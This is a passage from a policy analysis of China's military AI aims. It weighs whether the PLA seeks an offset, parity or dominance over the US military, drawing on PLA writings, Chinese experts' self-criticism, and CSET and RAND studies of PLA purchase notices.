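The claim that China could overtake the United States draws on a Chinese driving metaphor, *wandao chaoche*, or overtaking on the curve. A driver may pass a car with a stronger engine in a bend, where both have to slow down, by taking a tighter line. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, applied the phrase to AI in 2017 and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

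The choice of translation also affects how the phrase is understood. *Battlefield Singularity* translates it as "change paradigms", which omits the idea of overtaking a rival. Kania's later work restores that idea with a version closer to "turn sharply to surpass".

The military argument is roughly that AI could let China compete with the United States without first overtaking it in older military technology. The United States spent decades and a great deal of money on stealth aircraft, precision weapons and the networks that connect them. If AI changes what wins battles, some of that investment loses its value, and China can put its money directly into the new kind of force.

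Whether China can use AI to overtake the United States depends on how much of the old American advantage carries over. In the PLA's own three-stage scheme, AI builds on modern weapons and good networks. A military with better networks and more data from real operations would therefore start with an advantage and might extend it. The shift to AI helps China most if it makes older equipment matter less, for instance because thousands of cheap drones can do the work of a few expensive aircraft.

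Kania compared the PLA with the Soviet military, whose theorists understood before the Americans did how information technology would change war. They developed the idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which links sensors to long-range weapons, but the United States had the better technology. Kania thought the PLA was in a stronger position because it had both the ideas and the technological base. But the Soviet case also shows that a military can have the right theory first and still fall behind.

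Kania (2020) discussed actual weapons in more detail than before in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*. According to that paper, the systems that Chinese developers called autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on existing strengths in missiles and unmanned systems, and their sophistication was difficult to evaluate.

In scholarly work up to 2021, Kania still held that the PLA wanted to overtake the US military, not just match it. But Kania now wrote that PLA authors used "intelligentization" in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways, and that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical about it. Kania also did not regard Chen's article on the singularity as official or entirely authoritative, although similar ideas recurred elsewhere. These qualifications weaken the impression of a single, coherent Chinese plan.

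### RAND's study of 16 journals

In a March 2026 study for RAND, Wang and colleagues looked at newer material, from January 2024 to July 2025. They searched 16 journals, adding to the list as they found more, and reviewed the faculty's publications at one college of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. They also ran keyword searches of *PLA Daily*, state television and other media for news and commentary.

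The sample is looser than it is usually described. The total of "more than 100" includes news and commentary as well as journal articles. PLA institutions publish only some of the 16 journals, and the rest are Chinese AI or defence-industry journals that often publish PLA researchers. The team could read only the abstracts of many papers. The papers were also too recent for citation counts to show which ones mattered.

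Wang and colleagues found that most of the research concerned kill chains, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Some papers covered detection and tracking, while others covered missile guidance, drone swarm coordination, or software that recommends options to a commander. Far fewer papers studied logistics.

A January 2025 article in *PLA Daily* illustrates what PLA authors hope for. Its writers, Gao and Chen, served in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which would lead a campaign against Taiwan. They described a system that works rather like a ride-hailing app. Headquarters would issue a live list of targets without assigning weapons to them in advance. Software would compare the available weapons and their expected damage, assign the strikes, and coordinate the units involved. *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains,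 but Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and machine teamwork, with no concrete applications.

The study supports different readings of China's aims. It describes the 2049 goal as "matching or exceeding" the US military, which covers both parity and dominance. Wang and colleagues quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor of military education, on creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". They also report that PLA authors hope AI will provide a low-cost asymmetric advantage. They conclude that the PLA sees a rare chance to "leapfrog the United States", but add that its AI priorities do not differ markedly from those of other countries.

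The emphasis on weapons is weaker evidence of priorities than it seems. The 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Electronic Information Warfare Technology*, so the team was bound to find many papers on missiles and jamming. Wang and colleagues defend the sample partly by noting that its contents match the PLA's stated interest in kill chains, which is a little circular. Technical papers also seldom reveal national aims. A better method of tracking ships would help either a navy that wanted to dominate the oceans or one that only wanted to keep American ships away from Taiwan.

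### The case for each reading

The texts that best support the view that China seeks dominance are those about overtaking a rival. In late 2020 General Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote that China had to "catch up, surpass" and move towards "actively designing how a war is fought", according to the South China Morning Post. Fu's "generational gap" supports this view more strongly, because Fu wants the gap to be in China's favour. In 2017 Kania had found that PLA writers feared a generational gap that would leave them behind the Americans.

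Bassler and Noon (2022), in *China's Ambitions for AI-Driven Future Warfare*, connect the PLA's pursuit of military AI with a Chinese challenge to the global order. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Noon most directly interprets China's aim as dominance, writing that China "believes it is racing toward AI-enabled future military dominance". But Noon leaves open whether China is close to a military revolution or "merely stumbling along", imitating earlier American efforts.

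I would put more weight on Xu than on Fu.

Xu helped run the PLA, while Fu teaches at a military college and was writing for a Party website. But Xu's phrase, as the newspaper quotes it, does not specify which country China should surpass or in what field. Overtaking the United States in AI-enabled warfare would also be a narrower achievement than overall dominance.

Fewer analysts firmly argue that China aims for parity with the United States, and the idea usually appears as half of a phrase such as "matching or exceeding". The strongest textual evidence for it is the PLA's goal of becoming a "world-class" military, if that term is translated modestly. PLA researchers also studied the Third Offset and Deep Green closely, and a military that copies its rival's projects may be trying to keep up. But imitation is easy for a follower, and a country can copy first and try to overtake later.

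The offset reading has the longest history, going back to Jiang's "trump card" weapons. Recent texts continue the theme. In 2024, Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of cheap drones and unmanned submarines that would divide up tasks among themselves and saturate an enemy's defences. Zeng served in the military district of Henan, an inland province, so his article is unlikely to be a naval war plan. The Department of War reports that PLA-affiliated authors recommend cyberattacks on an enemy's command networks and sensors early in a war. The written evidence is thinner for submarines and satellites. Wang and colleagues mention research on improving underwater images and infer that it might help the PLA identify submarines. Some of the PLA's purchase requests are also aimed at American strengths.

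Some analysts call the PLA's efforts an "offset", a term from American strategy that causes some confusion. The Third Offset was the United States' plan for keeping its military lead. By 2021 Kania had noted that the PLA does not describe its own efforts as an offset, though they could have that effect.

### "Strategic counterbalance"

The Department of War's 2025 report seems at first to support the offset reading. It lists three capabilities the PLA must have by 2027: winning a war over Taiwan, deterring other countries from joining in or taking advantage, and achieving "strategic counterbalance" against the United States. The Department describes counterbalance as the weak offsetting the strong. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, called the report the clearest account to date of what Xi wants by 2027.

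The counterbalance passage is about nuclear weapons and other means of strategic deterrence. The Department thinks counterbalance "likely" requires enough of them to deter or restrain American involvement in a war. It does not mention AI until a few pages later, under Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. A reader could reasonably connect the two passages, since a military that feels weaker than its opponent has good reason to look for the opponent's weak points. But the Department does not make that connection, and the counterbalance passage alone is not evidence of a plan to offset American power with AI.

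If PLA planners regard the US military as stronger, as the passage suggests, they are unlikely to think AI has already put them ahead. The Department also says recent PLA writings show growing confidence about escalation, including against the United States. These findings are compatible, because a weaker military may believe it can control a limited war close to home.

### Different aims or different dates

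The three readings are much easier to reconcile if each applies to a different date. For 2027 the offset reading fits best, because the PLA could keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan without equalling them worldwide. Parity fits 2035, when China wants to have basically completed its military modernization. Dominance, if it is an aim at all, belongs to 2049 or later. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* supports the idea of a sequence. It reports that the 2027 goal was added to the older timetable and that Xi confirmed in March 2021 that the older steps still stood. Xu's phrase "catch up, surpass" combines two of the aims, and a Chinese planner could hold all three without contradiction.

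However, the sequence is also an interpretation, since the terms offset, parity and dominance do not appear in the published goals for those years. The readings still differ on what the PLA would do if it became confident of keeping the United States out of a war over Taiwan. It could slow down if it wanted only an offset, but it would carry on if it wanted parity or dominance.

The PLA would want to find ships, jam radars and coordinate drones under any of the three readings of China's aims, so research on these tasks does not show which reading is right. Research on AI for operations far from China, such as software to supply a fleet in the Atlantic for months at a time, would be more telling, because a military that wanted only to hold off American forces in the western Pacific would have little use for it.

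The PLA's reaction to changes in American forces would also help show whether it wants an offset or parity. If the US Navy came to rely less on carriers and more on large numbers of small, dispersed vessels, PLA researchers seeking an offset should lose interest in finding carriers and start looking for weaknesses in the new fleet. If the PLA wanted parity, it would probably build a similar fleet.

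Some evidence from outside AI counts against the view that China seeks only to offset American military strengths. The Department of War reports that the Chinese navy aims to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, close to the 11 that US law requires the American navy to keep. Carriers are an expensive way to stop other carriers from approaching Taiwan, and they make more sense for a navy that expects to operate much further away.

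## What Chinese experts say about their own shortcomings

Many of the Chinese officers and engineers who hope AI will let the PLA overtake the US military also write that the PLA is behind. Their assessments seem to be good evidence of where the PLA stands, since they know it better than foreigners do and have no obvious reason to overstate US strength. How good the evidence is depends on who is writing, how much they know about either military, and what they are comparing the PLA with.

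### Bresnick's 59 articles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, June 2024) is the most detailed study of these complaints. Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese academic database, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with words about weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. Of the 130 relevant articles, which Bresnick read in full, 59 discussed barriers to developing or fielding military AI and related technology, such as sensors and data links.

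People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 were published without an affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

For each article, Bresnick logged the author's concerns about current technology, the difficulties of building or using it, and any recommendations. Bresnick also noted whether each problem was specific to China or common to all militaries. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations as signs of weakness. A call for standard datasets to test AI-guided missiles, for example, would count as a sign that China needed to make progress there. This inference is often sensible, but engineers in every military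 ask for better sensors, even when they already have the best ones.

Bresnick writes that "the majority" of the experts believed the United States was ahead in military AI. The executive summary uses the weaker "many", and Bresnick gives no count. If "the majority" means a majority of the 59 articles, it could be as few as 30, less than a quarter of the original 130. Bresnick chose the 59 because they discussed barriers, and people who write about barriers are probably more pessimistic than their colleagues. Pessimism was common in these articles, but they are not a representative sample of Chinese experts' views.

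Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory, who were among the bluntest, wrote that China's military use of AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick thought this was perhaps an overstatement. Several other authors based their comparison on press reports of American tests. The vast majority of the articles appeared before October 2022, when Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and before the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show how Chinese experts would rank the two militaries in the era of large language models.

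### Problems specific to China and problems both militaries share

Bresnick found that the Chinese authors shared several of the US military's worries about AI, including whether soldiers could trust it. The authors doubted that current systems could explain their recommendations, behave predictably or resist deliberate deception. They feared that an enemy would corrupt training data or jam the links to drones. Some wrote that it was often "impossible" to send information from a weapon or vehicle to a processing centre in real time.

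Bresnick thought that other problems, with military data, high-end sensors, technical standards and testing, might be "especially relevant" to the PLA. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data was still on paper and that units seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for over four decades and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on data from them might behave differently in a real battle. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Engineers also complained that China was developing uncrewed boats and submarines without firm common standards, which makes it harder for them to work together.

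The division between problems both militaries share and those particular to China is not very firm. In a summary of the study, Bresnick wrote that the data and sensor problems "may be unique to the PLA", a stronger claim than "especially relevant". But the full study lists managing and exploiting data among the difficulties both militaries face. Some of the Chinese authors claimed that US forces had postponed expanding their uncrewed fleets while trying to make existing systems work together, which is partly a problem of standards.

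Combat experience is probably the clearest difference. The US military can train software on data from its operations in recent decades, and the PLA has almost no comparable data. Even this advantage may be smaller in a war over Taiwan, because drone video of trucks in Afghanistan does little to help a program recognize a Chinese destroyer behind smoke and decoys.

### Dahm, Lee and the official admissions

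In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, reviewed commentaries in *PLA Daily* and other official media. Dahm found that the military scholars cited "uniformly" believed China was well behind the United States in military AI. The sample is small, since Dahm names fewer than a dozen articles. But Dahm also stresses that the PLA is "not a hive mind" and that its debates are often contrarian, which gives the scholars' agreement on this point some weight.

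Dahm noticed that these authors used the lag to make military AI seem more urgent. Some also thought the PLA trailed Russia. The Western studies of the AI industry that Dahm consulted ranked the United States first, with China catching up quickly, and did not mention a Russian lead. This suggests that some PLA authors overestimated foreign programmes.

Lee (2023), in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, combined Chinese and foreign assessments for a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Lee concluded that "seemingly most Chinese and many foreign analysts" thought the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI. Lee cites Dahm for the claim that Chinese assessments put the PLA behind the US military in AI, so the two studies should not count as separate confirmations of that claim.

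Lee also cites other Chinese evidence. In its 2019 defence white paper, Beijing judged that the PLA was far behind the leading edge of military technology and that the gap might widen, but this official judgment was about military technology in general. A Chinese technical assessment from 2018 was narrower and probably more useful. It found that the PLA had too few AI tools to process all the information its sensors were collecting.

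Lee also reports that in 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI thought China led in three of the six layers of AI technology, including data. Chinese officers, however, were complaining that they didn't have enough data. Both could be right. Chinese companies had enormous amounts of data about shoppers, drivers and faces, but a navy needs labelled sonar recordings, which online shops don't produce.

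### The complaints of 2024 and 2025

The more recent PLA texts that Wang and colleagues reviewed for RAND contain many of the same complaints. Researchers still described real-world data as scarce and poorly integrated. They reported limited sensors and few datasets for underwater operations, and a lack of training data for complex air combat. They also thought their algorithms needed to work better with small amounts of data, and proposed simpler models, synthetic data and extra training on small samples.

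Chinese experts also worried about whether commanders could use AI well. A June 2025 article in *PLA Daily* compared new equipment to a violin, which is only as good as the person playing it. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that officers had to learn what questions to put to an AI system, what its limits were, and who would answer for its mistakes. Others proposed standard training courses and a library of worked examples. The PLA navy's newspaper has run a series to help sailors understand intelligent warfare, including Zhang's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

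The repeated complaints are weak evidence that the PLA had made little progress since Bresnick's articles. A researcher with a new method for learning from small samples will usually begin the paper by explaining that data is scarce, and American researchers do the same. The complaint about commanders could even be a sign of progress, because officers are more likely to discover that they misuse AI tools once they have them. Wang and colleagues do not report that the Chinese researchers ranked the PLA against the US military. Their study shows which problems PLA researchers were working on, and the US military may have been working on the same ones.

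The two studies differ on strategic stability. Most of the scholars Bresnick cited feared that AI and other new technologies would undermine it, while Wang and colleagues found little about escalation. Chinese experts may have become less worried, but the difference could also come from what each study searched. Bresnick looked for articles on deterrence, nuclear weapons and strategic stability, whereas many of the 16 journals in the RAND study were about engineering.

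### How far to trust the complaints

Chinese experts without access to secret programmes may think the PLA is further behind than it is. They may also exaggerate its faults to get funding. One example of self-criticism quoted in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) is also a request for money. In 2016 a deputy political commissar of China's South Sea Fleet described the navy's technological weaknesses and then asked for "the government's determination and investment", without which the navy would "lag behind others".

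Self-criticism is partly a custom in the PLA. Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, found that five stock slogans about the force's failings had appeared in more than 500 *PLA Daily* articles since 2006. One of them, the "Five Incapables", means that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Units study such criticism in political training. Articles about individual units often follow a formula. In Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025), a digest of the PLA press, each such article described a problem and then how the unit had "solved" it, although the PLA had had the same problems for years.

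Blasko does not think the complaints are a trick to make foreigners relax, and the way the PLA publishes them supports his view. A government trying to look weak would presumably direct such complaints at foreigners, but most appear only in Chinese, and the slogans are missing from the defence white papers that Beijing writes for foreign readers. Blasko and Gunnell (2025), in *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, add that Chinese leaders do not show such doubts when they meet foreigners in public.

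Censorship, by contrast, reduces the number of published complaints. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Lee found that foreigners were losing access to Chinese sources. If published complaints become rarer in the next few years, the PLA may have solved its problems or may have stopped discussing them in public. So far, official criticism continues. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* describes a *PLA Daily* article that found "profound deficiencies" in the PLA's joint operations.

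Chinese authors may also be comparing the PLA with an idealized United States. They know about their own failed tests and missing data, but see American programmes mostly through strategies, budgets and successful demonstrations. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, raises the possibility that the PLA expects too much of AI itself. Such expectations would also make its existing systems seem worse than they are.

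PLA authors also see weaknesses in the US military. Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare*, a RAND study, reviewed Chinese articles on the US Navy's plan to spread its weapons across many ships. Some of the Chinese authors thought the navy had too few ships for this and lacked even a basic system for coordinating decisions. Others expected rivalry between the US services to hinder the plan. Some of their recent evidence comes from combat. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, *PLA Daily* described it as the first time a military had used AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results.

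The most credible complaints are about things the authors work with themselves. A naval academy researcher probably knows whether the academy's records are on paper, but knows much less about what software an American destroyer carries. The ranking is still some evidence, because if the PLA had been clearly ahead in military AI between 2020 and 2022, many Chinese defence experts would have had to be wrong or dishonest in the same direction.

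### Why American complaints do not settle the matter

Americans make similar complaints about their own side. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that America was unprepared. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had recently resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had already lost the AI contest to China. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce and so could not fully identify its members.

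The military whose experts report fewer or milder shortcomings is not necessarily ahead, because those reports depend on what each military thinks it needs as well as what it can do. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single scale from 0 to 100 could measure military AI. The PLA scores 40, and its experts think it needs 60 to win a war near its own coast, so they report a shortfall of 20. The US military scores 60, but its officials think it needs 100 to fight anywhere in the world, so they report a shortfall of 40. The US shortfall is 20 points larger, even though the US military scores 20 points higher.

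In practice, the PLA does judge itself by different standards than American analysts use. Cozad and colleagues found that the PLA judges itself on four broad themes, and that American assessments of the military balance hardly ever cover two of them, political reliability and the ability to mobilize. Cozad told Air & Space Forces Magazine that US leaders have not worried about political reliability since they created the all-volunteer force (*The US Thinks China Is a 'Near-Peer' Threat. Does China Agree?*). Of the five slogans Blasko counts, only the "Two Big Gaps" explicitly compares the PLA with foreign militaries, and it accounts for 78 of the 557 appearances he lists. The other four mostly measure the PLA against its missions or the Party's expectations.

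The number of complaints also depends on who is allowed to make them. Congress pays auditors to find and publish the Pentagon's faults, while the PLA publishes nothing comparable about its AI programmes. An American weakness is therefore more likely to become public than an equally serious Chinese one.

Even direct comparisons can leave both sides believing they are behind, because each knows its own failures and sees mainly the other's announcements. Both can be right only if they trail on different measures. The PLA could be behind in combat data, for example, and the US military in how quickly it buys software. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Bresnick wrote that it was "impossible to know which country is ahead, and in which applications". By March 2026, in CSET's *China’s AI Arsenal*, Bresnick and two colleagues were concentrating on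 how rapidly China was trying to bring AI into its forces.

Blasko and Gunnell recommend checking the PLA's self-assessments against what it does and refrains from doing. Some of the complaints about AI are specific enough to check this way. For instance, if PLA units are short of usable data, one would expect the PLA to be paying someone to collect, digitize and label it.

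## What the PLA's purchase records show

The PLA pays people to collect and organize data. In 2020 its ground forces signed two contracts for document collections on foreign military equipment, and another military buyer ordered a database of typical targets at sea to go with recognition software. These orders are known because the PLA publishes notices of many of its purchases. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Bresnick's study of Chinese complaints, have collected tens of thousands of these notices since 2020. Their three studies are now the richest public evidence of which AI products the PLA wants and who sells them.

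### Why the PLA advertises what it wants

China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization requires, so the PLA is looking for commercial suppliers. A start-up has to know about a job to bid for it, and needs a fairly detailed description to set a price. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found the PLA's requests "strikingly explicit" about sensitive work such as space and cyber operations. They think the PLA wrote the requests this way to reach firms outside the traditional arms industry.

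One purchase can produce several notices. A military buyer may start with an inquiry or a requirement, which describes something it lacks. It then invites bids and finally announces the winner. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) treated the early notices as signs of demand and the award notices as signs of supply and, "ultimately, capability". But it said the PLA had only "ostensibly received" what the awards covered.

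Fedasiuk and colleagues' collection holds 66,207 purchase notices from April to November 2020. About a quarter are confidential or secret, so outsiders can count them but learn little else. The PLA classifies about 52 percent of its requirements, which would reveal the most about its weaknesses, compared with 12 percent of awards and 5 percent of inquiries. Fedasiuk and colleagues also think that the PLA's largest AI projects are probably classified or missing from the collection for some other reason.

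### How 66,207 notices became 343 contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues kept only the 21,086 contract awards, then narrowed these to the 18,354 that were public, which range from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the contract titles for 14 terms, among them "algorithm", "autonomous", "unmanned", "prediction" and "intelligent". The search returned 523 contracts, and the team removed 180 that had little to do with AI. Searching for "learning", for instance, had returned contracts for military education as well as machine learning. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

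A search of this kind wrongly includes some contracts and misses others. One of the 343 contracts was for an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm that cost about $1,300 and may not contain anything an engineer would call AI. The search would have missed a neural network contract with a generic title such as "data processing module".

The choice of search terms can also change the total a great deal. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna searched more than 850,000 PLA purchase records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617 tenders. CSET used a much broader definition and found more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 alone.

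"PLA contract" is a loose term, because the PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. State-owned arms companies, theatre commands and military research institutes awarded the rest. The biggest buyer of AI, with 82 of the 343 AI contracts, was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of missiles and satellites. Its orders did not come from a fighting unit, though what it bought may well end up in PLA weapons.

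The service branches awarded 188 of the AI contracts, about 5 percent of their public awards, compared with about 1 percent for all other buyers combined. The Rocket Force awarded only four. Because it has most of China's land-based missiles, it is much more likely to have bought AI secretly or through another buyer than to have had so little interest in it.

### What military buyers ordered in 2020

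Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the contracts into seven applications and put those that did not clearly fit under "other".

| Application | Contracts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | Collision-avoidance system |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | 18% | Software for processing text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | Tools for predicting equipment faults |
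| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | Software for sorting online public opinion |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | Simulation service for a naval aviation university |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | Decision-making model for battalions and companies |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% | Recognition software for uncrewed boats |
| Other | 41 | 12% | Unclear |

Vehicles are the largest category of contracts and the one in which the use of AI is most doubtful. Most of these contracts were for aircraft, and the researchers had difficulty telling remotely piloted drones from autonomous ones. Sellers and buyers called nearly all the vehicles "intelligent" but seldom explained in the notices what that meant. In October 2020 the ground forces ordered "drone swarm targets", and the contract does not make clear what kind of engagement they had in mind.

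The PLA's purchases give more weight to logistics than its journals do. A RAND review of Chinese papers from 2024 and 2025 found far more research on finding and striking targets than on logistics. In the 2020 contracts, maintenance and logistics came third, with more than twice as many awards as target recognition. The PLA may buy more of what is ready to use, since software that predicts equipment failures is easier to find on the market than software that recognizes warships. But secrecy would produce the same pattern, because the PLA has more reason to hide a targeting program than a maintenance tool.

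Command and control accounts for only 15 contracts, although PLA authors often write about it. Fedasiuk and colleagues supplemented these records with company advertising. For example, a firm called StarSee released a demonstration in June 2020 that appeared to track Chinese aircraft near an American destroyer off California. StarSee chose what the demonstration showed. It claims the Chinese military as a partner or client, but the researchers could not confirm from the purchase records that the PLA had bought every system they described in this part of the study.

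### Who sells AI to the PLA

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) focused more on sellers than on products. They used keywords and a language model to identify 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They then used other language models to extract the names of bidders and winners, and checked a sample by hand. Of the 3,789 bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations where the subsidiaries disclosed those parents, and looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

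Of these 338 repeat winners, 243, or nearly three-quarters, were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. Two-thirds of the 243 were founded after 2010. The 2020 contracts had a similar mix of suppliers, with private companies making up 166 of 273.

A company that does not report state ownership may still be close to the state. The most successful of the 243, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has helped the Chinese government with surveillance. The parent reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. McFaul and colleagues write that many of these vendors "almost certainly" have indirect,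 informal or hidden ties to the state.

Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, whose products include military radars, won 90 contracts, and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Contracts won by state-owned companies were worth, on average, more than four times as much as those won by companies without declared state ownership. The larger contracts still tend to go to established suppliers, though Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion may have brought in many new ones.

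McFaul and colleagues see some evidence of real competition. Companies without declared state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61 percent) and state-owned companies (63 percent). All three rates are too high, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders. The comparison also covers only organizations that had won at least twice, so the rates could look alike even if hundreds of small private firms bid and never won while almost every state-owned bidder won something.

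### A 20 percent rise in award notices

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 210 notices, or about 20 percent. They report 16 percent, perhaps because they divided by the 2024 count, which would give just under 17.

The paper left out the first four months of each year because a set of contracts from early 2023 is missing, and it warned that the gap ruled out definitive conclusions. It nevertheless concluded on the next page that the PLA had "significantly expanded" its buying of AI.

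The PLA may have bought more AI in 2024, but the number of notices could have risen for other reasons. The PLA might have published a larger share of its purchases that year, or its buyers might have put the word "intelligent" in more titles because Xi wants intelligentization. The study does not give the number of notices for all goods in the same months, which would show whether AI's share had grown. The disclosed value of the awards rose 12.5 percent, more slowly than their number.

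Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 contracts from eight months of 2020. Measured against that count, purchases had more than tripled by 2024, but some of the apparent growth must come from the later study's broader criteria and different search method. It counts virtual reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data collection systems if they support AI or autonomy, and it uses a language model to find contracts that a search of titles would miss. CSET's researchers did not run American contracts through the same search, so the counts cannot show which military is buying more.

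### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues studied requests for proposal, which come a step before contract awards. They selected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from a larger set of documents, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They mostly left robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies, so the category that dominated the 2020 contracts is largely missing.

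Many of the requests were for decision support systems, which gather information and recommend options to a commander. Some buyers wanted software that would read news, social media and business data and predict social unrest or political tension. One asked for "trend prediction for certain types of events". Others wanted tools for more immediate military uses, such as matching intelligence from several sources to the location of a target, or controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Buyers also requested software to recognize people by their faces or their walk, recover deleted data, and make and detect deepfakes.

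Decision support is much more prominent in these requests than in the 15 command contracts of 2020. The PLA may have become more interested in it after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But the same interest would be easier to see in the later study, because a request describes what the buyer wants at some length, while an award may have a title like "smart management system".

Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, building prototypes and improving them quickly. That is reasonable, because in six months a company can adapt an existing program and demonstrate it, but would struggle to test it thoroughly and install it across a navy. The small budgets also reflect what the PLA is willing to publish. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system, though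 China certainly buys them.

Probasco and colleagues' findings are harder to check than those Fedasiuk and colleagues published in 2021. Fedasiuk and colleagues released the data behind their 343 contracts, while Probasco and colleagues cite none of the individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. They also chose not to count the requests by task, since many were too vague or covered several tasks. That is better than giving a false count, but readers can't tell whether "numerous" requests means 30 or 800.

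### American strengths at sea and in space

Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded in 2021 that PLA units and laboratories were "focused on" autonomous vehicles and surveillance under the sea, where the United States has long had an advantage. Only five of the contracts they examined were for autonomous underwater vehicles. Several others were related, including a seabed-mapping contract from the navy and work for its Submarine Academy on filtering out interference. These contracts all suggest an interest in the undersea domain, but they don't show that it was the main focus of the PLA's purchases. The researchers also relied partly on advertisements and research papers.

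The evidence on space was similarly thin. At least four contracts concerned "intelligent satellites" that could adjust their own orbits or approach other spacecraft. A satellite that can approach another might inspect, repair or damage it.

Fedasiuk made a stronger claim in Breaking Defense a month after the study came out, writing in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* that "dozens" of the contracts were for AI in electronic warfare, which would help the PLA jam and blind the networks that connect American forces. The study lists 29 contracts for information and electronic warfare combined, and some of those were for monitoring public opinion or protecting computers. The vehicle contracts may include jamming drones, which would raise the electronic warfare count somewhat.

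In the later records, Probasco and colleagues found a more explicit emphasis on countering American advantages, with many requests for ways to detect US naval forces on and under the water and to counteract US space systems. Some of the awards from those years fit this description. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to help swarms of underwater drones reorganize themselves during a mission. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences won one for algorithms to identify magnetic anomalies, which navies use to find submarines.

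Purchases like these are better evidence that China seeks an asymmetric offset than anything in the PLA's textbooks, because the PLA has committed money to a specific problem. They also suggest that it had not solved the problem, since a navy that could already track American submarines reliably would have less need to commission new ways of detecting them.

The same records contain evidence for parity. The CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul point out in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026) that several PLA requests resemble American programmes. The PLA wants large numbers of cheap drones, as the Pentagon did under its Replicator initiative. It also wants software to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of different services, much like the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The purchases therefore fit an offset, parity or both.

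### DeepSeek and Qwen on military networks

On November 20, 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report that covers PLA notices naming particular Chinese language models. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry mainly about American companies that build Chinese models into their products. The committees spent seven months on it and took documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

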